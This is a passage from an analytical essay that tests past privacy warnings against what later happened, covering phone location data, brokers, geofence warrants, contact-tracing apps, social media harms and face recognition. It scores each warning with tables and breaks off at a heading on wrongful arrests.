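In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how identifiable ordinary people are from 15 months of mobile phone records. The records covered 1.5 million customers of a carrier in a small European country. Each record gave the hour and the antenna that handled a call or text, but no name.

The researchers picked a few points at random from one person's record, then searched the whole dataset for everyone who had been near the same antennas in the same hours. If nobody else matched, the points singled that person out. Two points were enough for more than half the people, and four were enough for 95%. Someone who knew where a colleague had been on four occasions could therefore probably find the colleague's record and see the rest of their movements over the 15 months.

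Blurring the data did little to protect people. The share of people who were unique fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would leave about 79% as many people unique (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79). The study didn't attach names to the data, and an attacker would need to get the four points from another source. Its sample was also much smaller than the population of a large country, where more people might share the same points. But Farzanehfar and colleagues (2021) estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

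Armer had recognised ten people in a salary survey that contained no names because he happened to know them. The mobility study showed that the same weakness affects nearly everyone in a file of movements. After that, the absence of names was no longer a reasonable ground for dismissing worries about location data.

### What the carriers did with it

Until 2019 the large American carriers sold access to their customers' locations. According to the FCC's (2024) summary of the investigation into the carriers, each sold access to aggregators, which resold it to dozens of companies offering services such as roadside assistance. The carriers relied on these buyers to obtain customers' consent, and in many cases nobody obtained valid consent. EPIC had described this weakness in 2001.

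In 2018 reporters revealed that one buyer, Securus, let police look up phones' locations. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or similar document first, but a Missouri sheriff got the data after uploading what a court called "utterly irrelevant materials". According to the FCC, all four carriers kept selling the data after they learned of this, without adding reasonable safeguards. In April 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile more than $80 million, AT&T more than $57 million, Verizon almost $47 million and Sprint, which had since merged with T-Mobile, more than $12 million.

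The carriers argued that the FCC had denied them their right to a jury. The Record's *Supreme Court rules FCC fines punishing telecom giants for sharing location data* reports that T-Mobile lost its appeal in August 2025. AT&T won in one appeals court and Verizon lost in another. On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one. It reasoned that the FCC's process is lawful because its orders do not oblige anyone to pay. AT&T and Verizon had already paid, but future offenders can refuse, and the Justice Department must then decide whether to sue and prove the case to a jury.

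The promise of vigorous enforcement in 2002 therefore led to fines 22 years later, for conduct that reporters had exposed.

### Brokers, agencies and a priest

App developers and brokers mostly fell outside the 1999 law, as EPIC had feared. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) eventually acted against several of them under its general power to stop unfair business practices. In January 2024 it announced an order barring the broker X-Mode, by then renamed Outlogic, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. In December it announced similar action against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which claimed to process 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. On the same day it accused the broker Mobilewalla of collecting data from advertising auctions it had not won.

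Government agencies were among the customers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security was buying phone locations from Venntel and using them in immigration enforcement. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a carrier. Buying the data from a broker avoided the warrant requirement. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that three of its agencies had broken privacy rules when using such data. The FTC's order against Gravy and Venntel still makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

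Private buyers could pick out individuals too. In July 2021 *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, used commercially available data from the dating app Grindr to follow the phone of Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill, a senior official of the US bishops' conference. The site matched the phone to his home and workplace and reported that the phone had also been in gay bars. Burrill resigned. The insurer in the 2009 paper also has a close counterpart. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors of selling data on drivers' locations and driving habits to companies whose reports insurers used to set premiums.

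In the same month, a hacker broke into Gravy Analytics' cloud storage and posted samples containing tens of millions of location records. The leaked files listed thousands of apps, including games and dating apps. Some developers said they had never dealt with Gravy, which suggests that it got their users' data through advertising auctions. It is not known how many people the breach harmed.

### Police requests for everyone near a place

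Police who did not yet have a suspect also sought stored location data. With a geofence warrant, officers draw a boundary around the scene of a crime and require a company to identify the phones inside it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The warrant in *Chatrie* followed the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union. The robber took $195,000, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Google first gave police the locations, without names, of every phone within 150 metres of the credit union over one hour. It then gave them two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, both inside and outside that circle. Finally, it named three people, including Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury charged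 with the robbery. The method can therefore solve crimes, but everyone else in the circle also had their movements examined.

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. But it did not ban geofence warrants, and it left a lower court to decide whether each step of this warrant was lawful. The case also involved a demand to a company, not a purchase from a broker.

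A design change had a more immediate effect than the ruling. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. EFF recommended something close to this when it announced the 2009 paper, arguing that nobody can "buy, steal, or obtain by subpoena" data that a system never collects.

### A comparison from the pandemic

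Contact-tracing apps are an unusually good test of that argument because governments introduced different designs at the same time for the same purpose. In April 2020, about 300 researchers signed a joint statement warning that function creep in some designs could allow governments or companies to carry out unprecedented surveillance of society. They recommended designs that kept as much as possible on people's phones.

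Singapore's TraceTogether recorded which phones had been near one another. Each phone stored its own encounters in coded form, but the health ministry could decode them once the user had uploaded them. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said in June 2020 that the data was purely for contact tracing. The following January, the government told parliament that police could demand the data for criminal investigations and had already used it in a murder case. After an outcry, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

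Germany's Luca app kept a central, encrypted record of the restaurants and bars where people had checked in. In late 2021 police in Mainz were investigating a death outside a pub. The local health office helped them obtain Luca data as though there had been an infection, and officers contacted 21 guests as possible witnesses. German law prohibited this, and the prosecutors apologised.

In Apple and Google's design, by contrast, phones broadcast random codes that changed every few minutes, and each phone stored the codes it received. A user who tested positive could upload the codes their own phone had sent. Every other phone then downloaded these and checked them against its own stored codes, so no server had a list of who had met whom. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App used this system.

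The two German apps make the fairest comparison, because both operated under the same police forces and national privacy laws. Police obtained records from Luca, and there is no known case of their obtaining contacts from the Corona-Warn-App. By the five-part rule, the warning was a partial hit for the central designs, since the misuse happened but on a very small scale. For the Apple and Google design it looks like an averted harm, with trouble where people did not follow the advice. However, the evidence is only a handful of incidents. The safer design also gave health officials much less information about where infections were spreading. In 2021 researchers found that Android phones using it had been writing the codes to system logs that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google issued a fix.

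### Who foresaw the market

| Part | EPIC, 2001 | Blumberg and Eckersley, 2009 | Researchers' statement, 2020 (central designs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Right: companies will store customers' positions | Right: everyday systems will record movements | Right: records will show who met whom |
| Misuse | Right: disclosure without real consent, and legal demands | Right: purchase, legal demands and theft | Right: use outside public health |
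| Who commits it | Right: carriers, their contractors and the police | Right: police, insurers, hackers and others | Right: governments |
| Who is hurt | Right: phone customers | Right: anyone the systems record | Right: users of the apps |
| Scale and date | Unstated | Right on the decade, scale unstated | Wrong: a few investigations |
| Verdict | Hit | Hit | Partial hit |

Copps was partly right. The questions about consent reached regulators only after carriers had violated customers' privacy, as he warned. But he was wrong that weak privacy rules would drive customers away and hold back the industry, since hundreds of millions of people switched on location services. PCIA's dismissal was also wrong, because although technology that could protect people existed, as the toll designs show, companies that profited from the data had little reason to adopt it.

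The record on the broker market is more mixed than the table suggests. EPIC saw that data would pass through intermediaries and that companies other than carriers would escape the law. The Congressional Research Service recorded the fear that information about people's daily habits would be sold. Blumberg and Eckersley expected buyers but said little about sellers, and they gave more space to tolls and travel cards than to phone apps. CDT's bulletins of 1996 and 1998 concentrated on what the government would require carriers to do, not on the data it might one day buy. None of these warnings described advertising auctions that send a phone's position to companies its owner has never heard of, including those that lose the bidding.

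## Social media: warnings about violence, data misuse, polarisation and children

Warnings about credit files and location data mainly concerned what companies would learn about people. With social media, critics also worried about what people would see and how it would affect them. Some of these warnings are much harder to judge, because a change in someone's politics or mood can have many causes, while a leaked file is easy to document.

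### Incitement in Myanmar

Facebook became popular in Myanmar in 2011 and 2012, as the country was emerging from military rule. Buddhist nationalists used it to spread fear of Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine.

*Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), an account by local digital rights activists, lists the warnings Facebook received. In November 2012 and October 2013, Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of the group MIDO, told Facebook executives at international conferences that hate speech was spreading. MIDO then emailed to ask how to get dangerous posts reviewed, but nobody replied. In November 2013, the journalist Aela Callan took the same concerns to Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice-president. According to Reuters, Schrage put Callan in touch with a project to bring the internet to developing countries and with two other officials.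 Callan said none of them could deal with the problem.

In 2014 a false rumour of a rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In March 2015 Matt Schissler, a researcher who had worked in Myanmar, visited Facebook's headquarters and told an employee who asked that a genocide against the Rohingya was possible. Two months later the technology entrepreneur David Madden gave a talk there to about a dozen staff, with others watching by video. "They were warned so many times," Madden told reporters for *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*.

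The activists also explained how the harm would happen. Organised groups with a political aim were producing much of the hatred, Facebook's ranking system favoured posts that provoked strong reactions, and almost nobody at the company could read Burmese. Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in May 2014 and four in November 2015, when it had 7.5 million users in Myanmar. The company blamed users for lacking digital literacy and not reporting enough posts. It translated its reporting tool, but had too few people to read the reports.

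In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning in Rakhine. NDTV reported that some 700,000 Rohingya fled. The following year a United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and judged its response slow and ineffective. BSR, a consultancy Facebook had hired to review its role, found that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed.

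The activists compiled their list afterwards and had an interest in showing that they had foreseen the danger, but Callan's emails and Facebook's own admissions support the main points. It is less clear how much of the violence Facebook caused. Deadly attacks on the Rohingya had already taken place in 2012, when few people in Myanmar were online, and the UN mission asked for an independent study of the question. The warning still counts as a hit under the five-part rule. It was that people would use Facebook to incite mass violence against Muslims, and they did. Schissler was also right about the possible scale, though he gave no date.

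It is unclear whether one later warning was accurate. On 9 September 2017 Victoire Rio, who worked at the technology hub Phandeeyar, emailed Facebook that a campaign on its Messenger service could trigger violence across the country. Violence on that scale did not follow. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later credited the company's systems, then apologised after activists objected in an open letter. There is no good evidence about why the wider violence did not happen.

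### Friends' data and Cambridge Analytica

In 2007 Facebook began letting outside developers build apps on its platform. When someone installed one, such as a quiz, the developer could also collect information about that person's friends, who might never have heard of the app. In 2009 Elizabeth Denham, then Canada's assistant privacy commissioner, concluded that Facebook did too little to control what data developers took, and recommended that the company stop giving them data about people who had not installed the app. The same year the American Civil Liberties Union published a quiz that showed Facebook users how much information a quiz could collect about them and their friends.

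Facebook left this access largely in place until 2014. When the consequences became a scandal, Denham was the UK's Information Commissioner and led the investigation. Denham set out the events in ICO (2020), the investigation's final letter to Parliament. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, built a personality quiz app. In April 2014 Facebook announced limits on friends' data but gave existing apps a grace period. Kogan asked to keep the old access after May 2015, and Facebook refused, but the app kept collecting data in the meantime. In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell data to SCL, the group behind the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

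About 300,000 people used the app, but Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million. SCL matched about 30 million of them to its files on American voters by name, date of birth and location. It then estimated their politics from their Facebook "likes" and predicted personality traits, and grouped similar people together as targets for adverts.

Denham's 2009 warning was accurate. Developers could take data about users' friends without their real consent, and one developer sold it for a purpose the friends knew nothing about.

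Much of the fear that Cambridge Analytica could steer voters with this data rested on the company's own marketing, which claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Denham's investigators thought this was probably an exaggeration. They found that SCL had built its models mostly with free, widely used software. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees privately doubted them. The investigators could not establish whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data. They found that it could not have been used in the UK's referendum on leaving the European Union, because the data SCL received was about American voters.

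In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee objected that Denham's letter was narrow and left out newer allegations, including a report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African American voters. The investigators also did not test whether any advert changed a vote. Other research suggests that such effects are usually small. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. But most of those experiments tested visits, calls and letters rather than adverts matched to personality. The evidence so far leans against the warning about mass persuasion but does not settle the question.

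Regulators and courts have punished Facebook for how it handled the data. It paid £500,000 in the UK and, according to MLex (2026), agreed to a $5 billion settlement in the United States in 2019. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, to pay $25 billion. Jurors had counted 43,899,720 violations of state law, which carried a maximum penalty of $219 billion (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The violations were misleading public statements (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*), so the order provides no new evidence on persuasion. Meta plans to appeal.

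### Filter bubbles

In *Republic.com* (2001) the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people would use the internet to avoid opinions they disliked, and that groups of like-minded people would then become more extreme. Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) put more of the blame on algorithms, which choose what each person sees without revealing what they leave out. Both writers expected political division to grow. Researchers often measure this as affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

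During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked one. The three-month study included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users given the changed feed saw noticeably different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources in people's feeds by about a third and again found no measurable change in attitudes.

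An experiment published in 2025 did find an effect. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, researchers used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,250 people. When they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down, participants felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Moving those posts up made participants feel colder towards it.

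Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the platform's own ranking. They paid American X users to spend seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, and 4,965 people finished the study. The result depended on where people had started:

| | Chronological users who switched the algorithm on | Algorithmic users who switched it off |
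|---|---|---|
| Choosing policy priorities favoured by Republicans | Up 4.7 percentage points | No significant change |
| Calling criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | Up 5.5 points | No significant change |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | Up 7.4 points | No significant change |
| Affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |

The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Gauthier and colleagues think its effects lasted because it led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they switched it off. If so, the 2020 experiment could have missed an effect that had happened years earlier. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and the increase in people following political activists was only 2.3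 points and could have been due to chance.

The findings also support Pariser only in part. He was right that hidden algorithmic filtering could change people's opinions. But a filter bubble should push people further towards the side they already favour, whereas X's algorithm moved opinion in one direction on average.

None of these experiments can settle what social media did to politics over a decade, partly because they change only the participants' feeds and leave the rest of society as it was. If social media has made politicians angrier, people in both groups hear the same angry politicians, so comparing the groups can't detect the effect.

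Small effects may also build up. Suppose a ranked feed increases polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations every three months. No experiment described here could reliably detect that, yet after ten years it would add up to a large change of 0.4 standard deviations. The effect could just as well fade as people get used to the feed, and a study lasting a few weeks can't show which would happen.

A longer comparison by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among the groups of Americans least likely to use the internet, such as the elderly. Social media is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, although people who never go online can still be influenced by politicians and television presenters who do. Sunstein and Pariser were right that feeds would become personal, but it is still unclear whether they were right about polarisation.

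### Strangers online

The first big alarm about children and social media was about sexual predators. In the usual story, a man pretended to be a child to trick a young victim into meeting him. In 2006 the US House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have required many schools and libraries to keep children off social networking sites, but it never became law.

Such crimes happened, but that version was misleading. In 2008 Janis Wolak and colleagues at the University of New Hampshire reviewed research on sex crimes that began online, including national surveys of police. They found that most victims were teenagers who knew they were talking to an adult, and only about 5% of offenders had pretended to be teenagers. Warning young children about impostors would have done little to protect a 14-year-old who believed she was in a relationship.

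The alarm also included little about what the platforms themselves might do. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a judgment from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, quotes a 2019 internal Meta document reporting that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In 2020 a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Offenders did not always have to search for children, because software suggested them. The warning was right about the misuse but wrong about the typical method and victim.

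### Teenagers' mental health

In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt later argued that smartphones and social media were a major cause of a broader decline in young people's mental health. They pointed to lost sleep, less time with friends and constant comparison with others. Critics also blame features such as infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling.

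Twenge and Haidt's case begins with the timing of the rise in depression among young people. In New Mexico, for example, the court found that major depressive episodes among young people had more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. But many other things changed in those years, and the judge also cited evidence that genes, family, neighbourhood and wider social conditions affect mental health.

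Researchers have therefore looked at whether teenagers who use more technology are unhappier. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues reanalysed the same surveys, separating social media from other screen use and girls from boys. For girls they generally found associations of 0.11 to 0.24, or roughly 1% to 6% of the variation. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side chose to measure. Neither analysis can show whether technology use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

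Facebook allowed a better test because it opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. In 2022 Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not. They estimated that its arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. In 2024, however, Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments, many of which asked people to cut down on social media. He found an average effect of 0.088, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

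The two estimates are almost identical, so much of the dispute is about how certain the effect is and how much it matters. Suppose 10% of teenagers are depressed, and social media worsens everyone's mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. If mental health follows a bell curve, the share above the same threshold rises to about 11.6%. That is 16 more depressed teenagers in every thousand, which is a serious harm. But doubling the rate to 20% would take a shift of about 0.44 standard deviations, roughly five times as large.

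The effect may be bigger now, because the students of 2004 were older than today's teenage users and had no infinite scroll. Still, given these figures, social media could be harming a great many teenagers without being the main cause of the rise in depression.

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, places these fears in a long series of similar alarms, but she does not think a lack of proof clears the companies. In a report from the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that firms withhold data, change their products faster than anyone can study them, and use the missing evidence to resist regulation. A company's dismissal of these fears is therefore less convincing when it holds the data. Meta's internal research was less reassuring than its public position. A 2022 presentation quoted in the New Mexico judgment reported that 18.3% of teenagers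 using Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, though such behaviour is not the same as a mental illness.

### What the 2026 verdicts decided

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. The jurors held Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for her depression and anxiety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that the companies had blamed her difficult upbringing and denied that social media is clinically addictive. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

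The verdict is about whether the platforms harmed one person, Kaley. A civil jury in California has to decide whether the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the main cause. The jury does not estimate how many other people suffered the same harm. Kaley's case was also a test case chosen from thousands, according to Associated Press' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Test cases are not a random sample, so this one can't show what share of teenagers the platforms have harmed. The verdict is still evidence that such harm can happen, and it came from jurors who heard both sides' witnesses.

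In New Mexico, a jury found in March that Meta had broken consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the penalty at $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The judge had told jurors to count under-18s who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used it if Meta had done so. The penalty therefore measures the extent of Meta's deception, and a teenager could be counted without ever having been ill.

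The judge went further in August, finding that problematic social media use is "a cause" of the state's youth mental health crisis. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta must pay another $567 million. The finding relied partly on a warning from the US Surgeon General and on testimony from a psychiatrist who was seeing many more patients addicted to digital media. Such evidence can support the claim that social media contributes to the crisis, but it can't establish how much.

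Later that month Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion, and possibly $17.1 billion, to settle claims by more than 50 attorneys general, according to MLex. A settlement does not show whether the company caused the alleged harm, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that several other test cases also ended in settlements.

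There is now good evidence that social media has harmed some teenagers, but the broader warning that it caused most of the decline in young people's mental health is still unresolved.

### Specific warnings and general ones

| Warning | Technical capability | Misuse | Who commits it | Who is hurt | Scale and date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement in Myanmar, 2012–15 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Scale right, date unstated | Hit |
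| App access to friends' data, 2009 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Unstated | Hit |
| Steering voters by personality | Unproven | Attempted | Right | Unproven | Unproven | Open |
| Filter bubbles, 2001 and 2011 | Right | Unproven | Right | Unproven | Unproven | Open |
| Online predators, mid-2000s | Right | Right | Wrong on typical method | Wrong on typical age | Unstated | Partial hit |
| Teenagers' mental health, from 2011 | Right | Right on compulsive use | Right | Right for some | Unproven | Open |

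The two clearly accurate warnings named a particular platform and described how the harm would happen. The warnings about society in general are mostly unresolved. This suggests that specific warnings are easier to check, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate. Anyone can find out whether an app collected friends' data, but to find out whether social media polarised a country, we would need to know what the country would have been like without it.

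Unlike Sunstein in 2001, the people who warned about Myanmar also had the advantage of having already seen online rumours lead to deaths in the same country, so they were predicting more of something that had begun. The Myanmar case is well known partly because the violence happened, and Rio's email shows that even a specific, well-informed warning could be followed by much less violence than its author feared.

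## Biometrics: face recognition, fingerprints and identity databases

In January 2001, cameras at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, scanned the faces of about 100,000 people without their knowledge. Software compared each face with police photographs of known criminals. It picked out 19 people, said to be pickpockets and ticket scalpers, but police arrested none of them, Nguyen reported in *Here's Looking At You, Kid* (2002). Journalists called the event the "Snooper Bowl". Joseph Atick, a pioneer of face recognition, thought the fiasco had doomed the industry, according to Longreads. But that June, Tampa's police began using software from his company, Visionics, to scan people in the streets of Ybor City, a nightlife district.

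### Checking one face and searching many

Biometric systems do two jobs. In verification, someone claims an identity and the system compares their face or fingerprint with one stored record, as when a person unlocks a phone. In a search, the system compares an unknown face with every record in a database. Verification is the easier problem, as Bowyer explained in *Face Recognition Technology* (2004).

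In both cases the software turns a face into a set of measurements and calculates how similar they are to the stored ones. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match when the similarity is above it. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more of the people the police are looking for, and only better software can reduce both errors at once.

Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking a stolen phone, which is low enough for most owners. If police use the same system to search ten million driving licence photos for a man seen in a security video, they should expect 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 wrong matches, whether or not his own photo is in the database. Those 100 people will be among those who look most like him, so an officer or witness who checks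 the results by eye can easily make the same mistake as the software.

Searching a crowd for a few wanted people causes a similar problem. Mother Jones' *Up Close and Personal* (2002) calculated that a 99.9% accurate device would produce 1,000 false alarms for every wanted person it caught. This figure assumes about one person in a million is wanted.

### Two arguments against the cameras

Jay Stanley and Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the Ybor City police logs under Florida's open-records law. Their report, *Drawing a Blank* (2002), found 14 possible matches in the logs over four days in July 2001, all of them wrong. In two cases the software had matched a man with a woman. But the trial was a poor test of whether the system could catch anyone, because operators had to zoom in on each face by hand. On one Friday night they captured 457 faces out of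 an estimated 125,000 visitors.

The police stopped using the system that August and abandoned it in 2003. A police captain explained that "it didn't work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*.

Palm Beach airport ran a better test in 2002. Reason's *Face the Facts* reports that 15 employees whose photos were in the database walked through a checkpoint a total of 958 times in four weeks. The system recognised them 455 times, or 47%. It also raised 1,081 false alarms. Bowyer notes that these were only about 0.4% of the faces it captured, but they outnumbered the correct alarms by more than two to one.

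The ACLU made this unreliability its main argument. Stanley told Reason (2002) that reliable face recognition was "science fiction, which is not our line of work". In a statement opposing face recognition in airports, the ACLU said that discussing the technology's dangers and benefits in detail was "beside the point" while the technology performed so badly.

Philip Agre, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the opposite approach in *Your Face Is Not a Bar Code* (2001), asking what would happen once face recognition worked. He warned that different organisations could link their cameras and follow a person from place to place, even before anyone knew the person's name. Criminals could get the records, and people would avoid public activities that might offend someone powerful. Agre wanted the public to decide whether to accept the technology "before the practice becomes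 entrenched and people start getting hurt".

The ACLU also warned of abuse. Stanley and Steinhardt pointed out that police had gone from looking for terrorists at a football match to looking for petty criminals and runaways on the street. Bowyer thought this warning was in tension with the complaint that the technology didn't work, since a technology that doesn't work can't be much of a threat to privacy, but accepted that it might improve and become a threat later. A system that often makes mistakes can also do harm if police trust it.

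Supporters also made bad predictions. *Time* magazine described the Super Bowl system as "disguise-proof", but Stanley and Steinhardt cite a security consultant who found that ordinary glasses could confuse the Ybor City software.

### How accuracy changed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition for decades. In one series of tests, with the software set to wrongly accept one impostor in a thousand, the best systems failed to recognise the right person 79% of the time in 1993, 54% in 1997, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006. NIST later tested searches of large databases. The best software failed to find the right person in 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and, in a database of 12 million people, 0.2% in 2018.

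These tests mostly used good photographs taken from the front, and software does worse with blurred faces in security video. But results on the street have also improved greatly since Tampa. In the year to September 2025, London's police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras. The system raised about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false, and the operations led to 962 arrests.

The claim that face recognition didn't work was correct in 2002, but it was a poor reason to put off debating what the technology would do, and it has held up less well than Agre's argument.

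| Part | What Agre expected in 2001 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Cameras will recognise people in public | They do in London and in many Chinese cities | Right |
| Misuse | Tracking people and discouraging activities that offend the powerful | Chinese police track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority | Right |
| Who commits it | Governments and other powerful organisations | Governments, and at least one entertainment company | Right |
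| Who is hurt | People who appear in public | The same, especially minorities and critics | Right |
| Scale and date | No figure or date | Gradual growth over two decades | Unstated |

*The Troubling Future for Facial Recognition Software* describes the use of face recognition to track Uyghurs and catch jaywalkers. In 2022 the entertainment company that owns Madison Square Garden in New York used face recognition to keep lawyers out of its venues if their firms were suing it, including a mother who had brought her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show.

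Agre's warning therefore counts as accurate, though he set no date by which it had to come true. The evidence for continuous tracking comes mainly from China. In the United States, the better-documented harm is false identification, which the ACLU focused on.

### Whose faces the software gets wrong

In 2004 Lucas Introna and David Wood warned in *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* that "all faces are not equal" to face recognition algorithms. The best-known evidence came 14 years later, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three companies' software classified 1,270 faces as male or female. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The software did not try to identify anyone, so the study could not show how often police searches go wrong.

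NIST's 2019 study of face identification tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms developed in China did not have the high error rate for East Asian faces. In database searches, NIST detected no racial gap in false matches for some of the most accurate algorithms.

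The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar uses this pattern to argue that the technology is not inherently biased. In *Why Fear Data*, he attributes the gap to a shortage of training photographs of minorities, and blames privacy laws for making the shortage worse. A shortage of photographs fits the Chinese results. But police don't always use the better software that exists, or choose a setting that avoids the problem.

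In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police used to search their national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. Police leaders had earlier raised the threshold for a match to reduce the gap. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and police leaders reversed the decision after officers complained that they were getting far fewer leads.

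Introna and Wood's warning was accurate, although the gap depends heavily on which software police buy and how they set it.

### Where the photographs came from

A face recognition search can only identify people who are in the database. In 2001 this was a serious obstacle to finding terrorists, since police had photographs of few of them. Driving licences provided a much larger supply of faces. Florida's police system was among the oldest in the country, and in 2021 more than 260 agencies could search its tens of millions of mug shots and licence photos, according to Common Dreams. Santa Clara University's *You Cannot Encrypt Your Face* points out that over half of American adults were in a police face recognition network simply because they had a licence. People had posed for these photos to get permission to drive, so their use in police searches is function creep on a very large scale.

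Hartzog and Selinger listed several barriers to building a large private database of names and faces from photos on the internet, including website terms that prohibited automated copying, but they warned that these barriers were weakening. Google had already built a system of this kind and decided not to release it.

The start-up Clearview AI ignored the prohibitions. In January 2020 the *New York Times* revealed that the company had copied three billion photos from Facebook, YouTube and other sites, and that hundreds of police forces had used its search tool. A user uploads a photo of a stranger and gets other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. The company later said its collection had passed 50 billion images.

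Legal action has limited Clearview's business without ending it. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States, but it could still sell to police. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview responded that it had no EU customers and that the authority had no jurisdiction over it.

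The database has also helped victims of serious crimes. Ben-Shahar describes a 2023 operation in which the US Department of Homeland Security used a private face recognition tool to identify 311 children in sexual abuse images, and rescued some of them from continuing abuse. Many warnings about face recognition don't mention such benefits. The benefits don't make the warnings false, but they matter when deciding whether to ban the technology or restrict it.

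### Wrongful arrests

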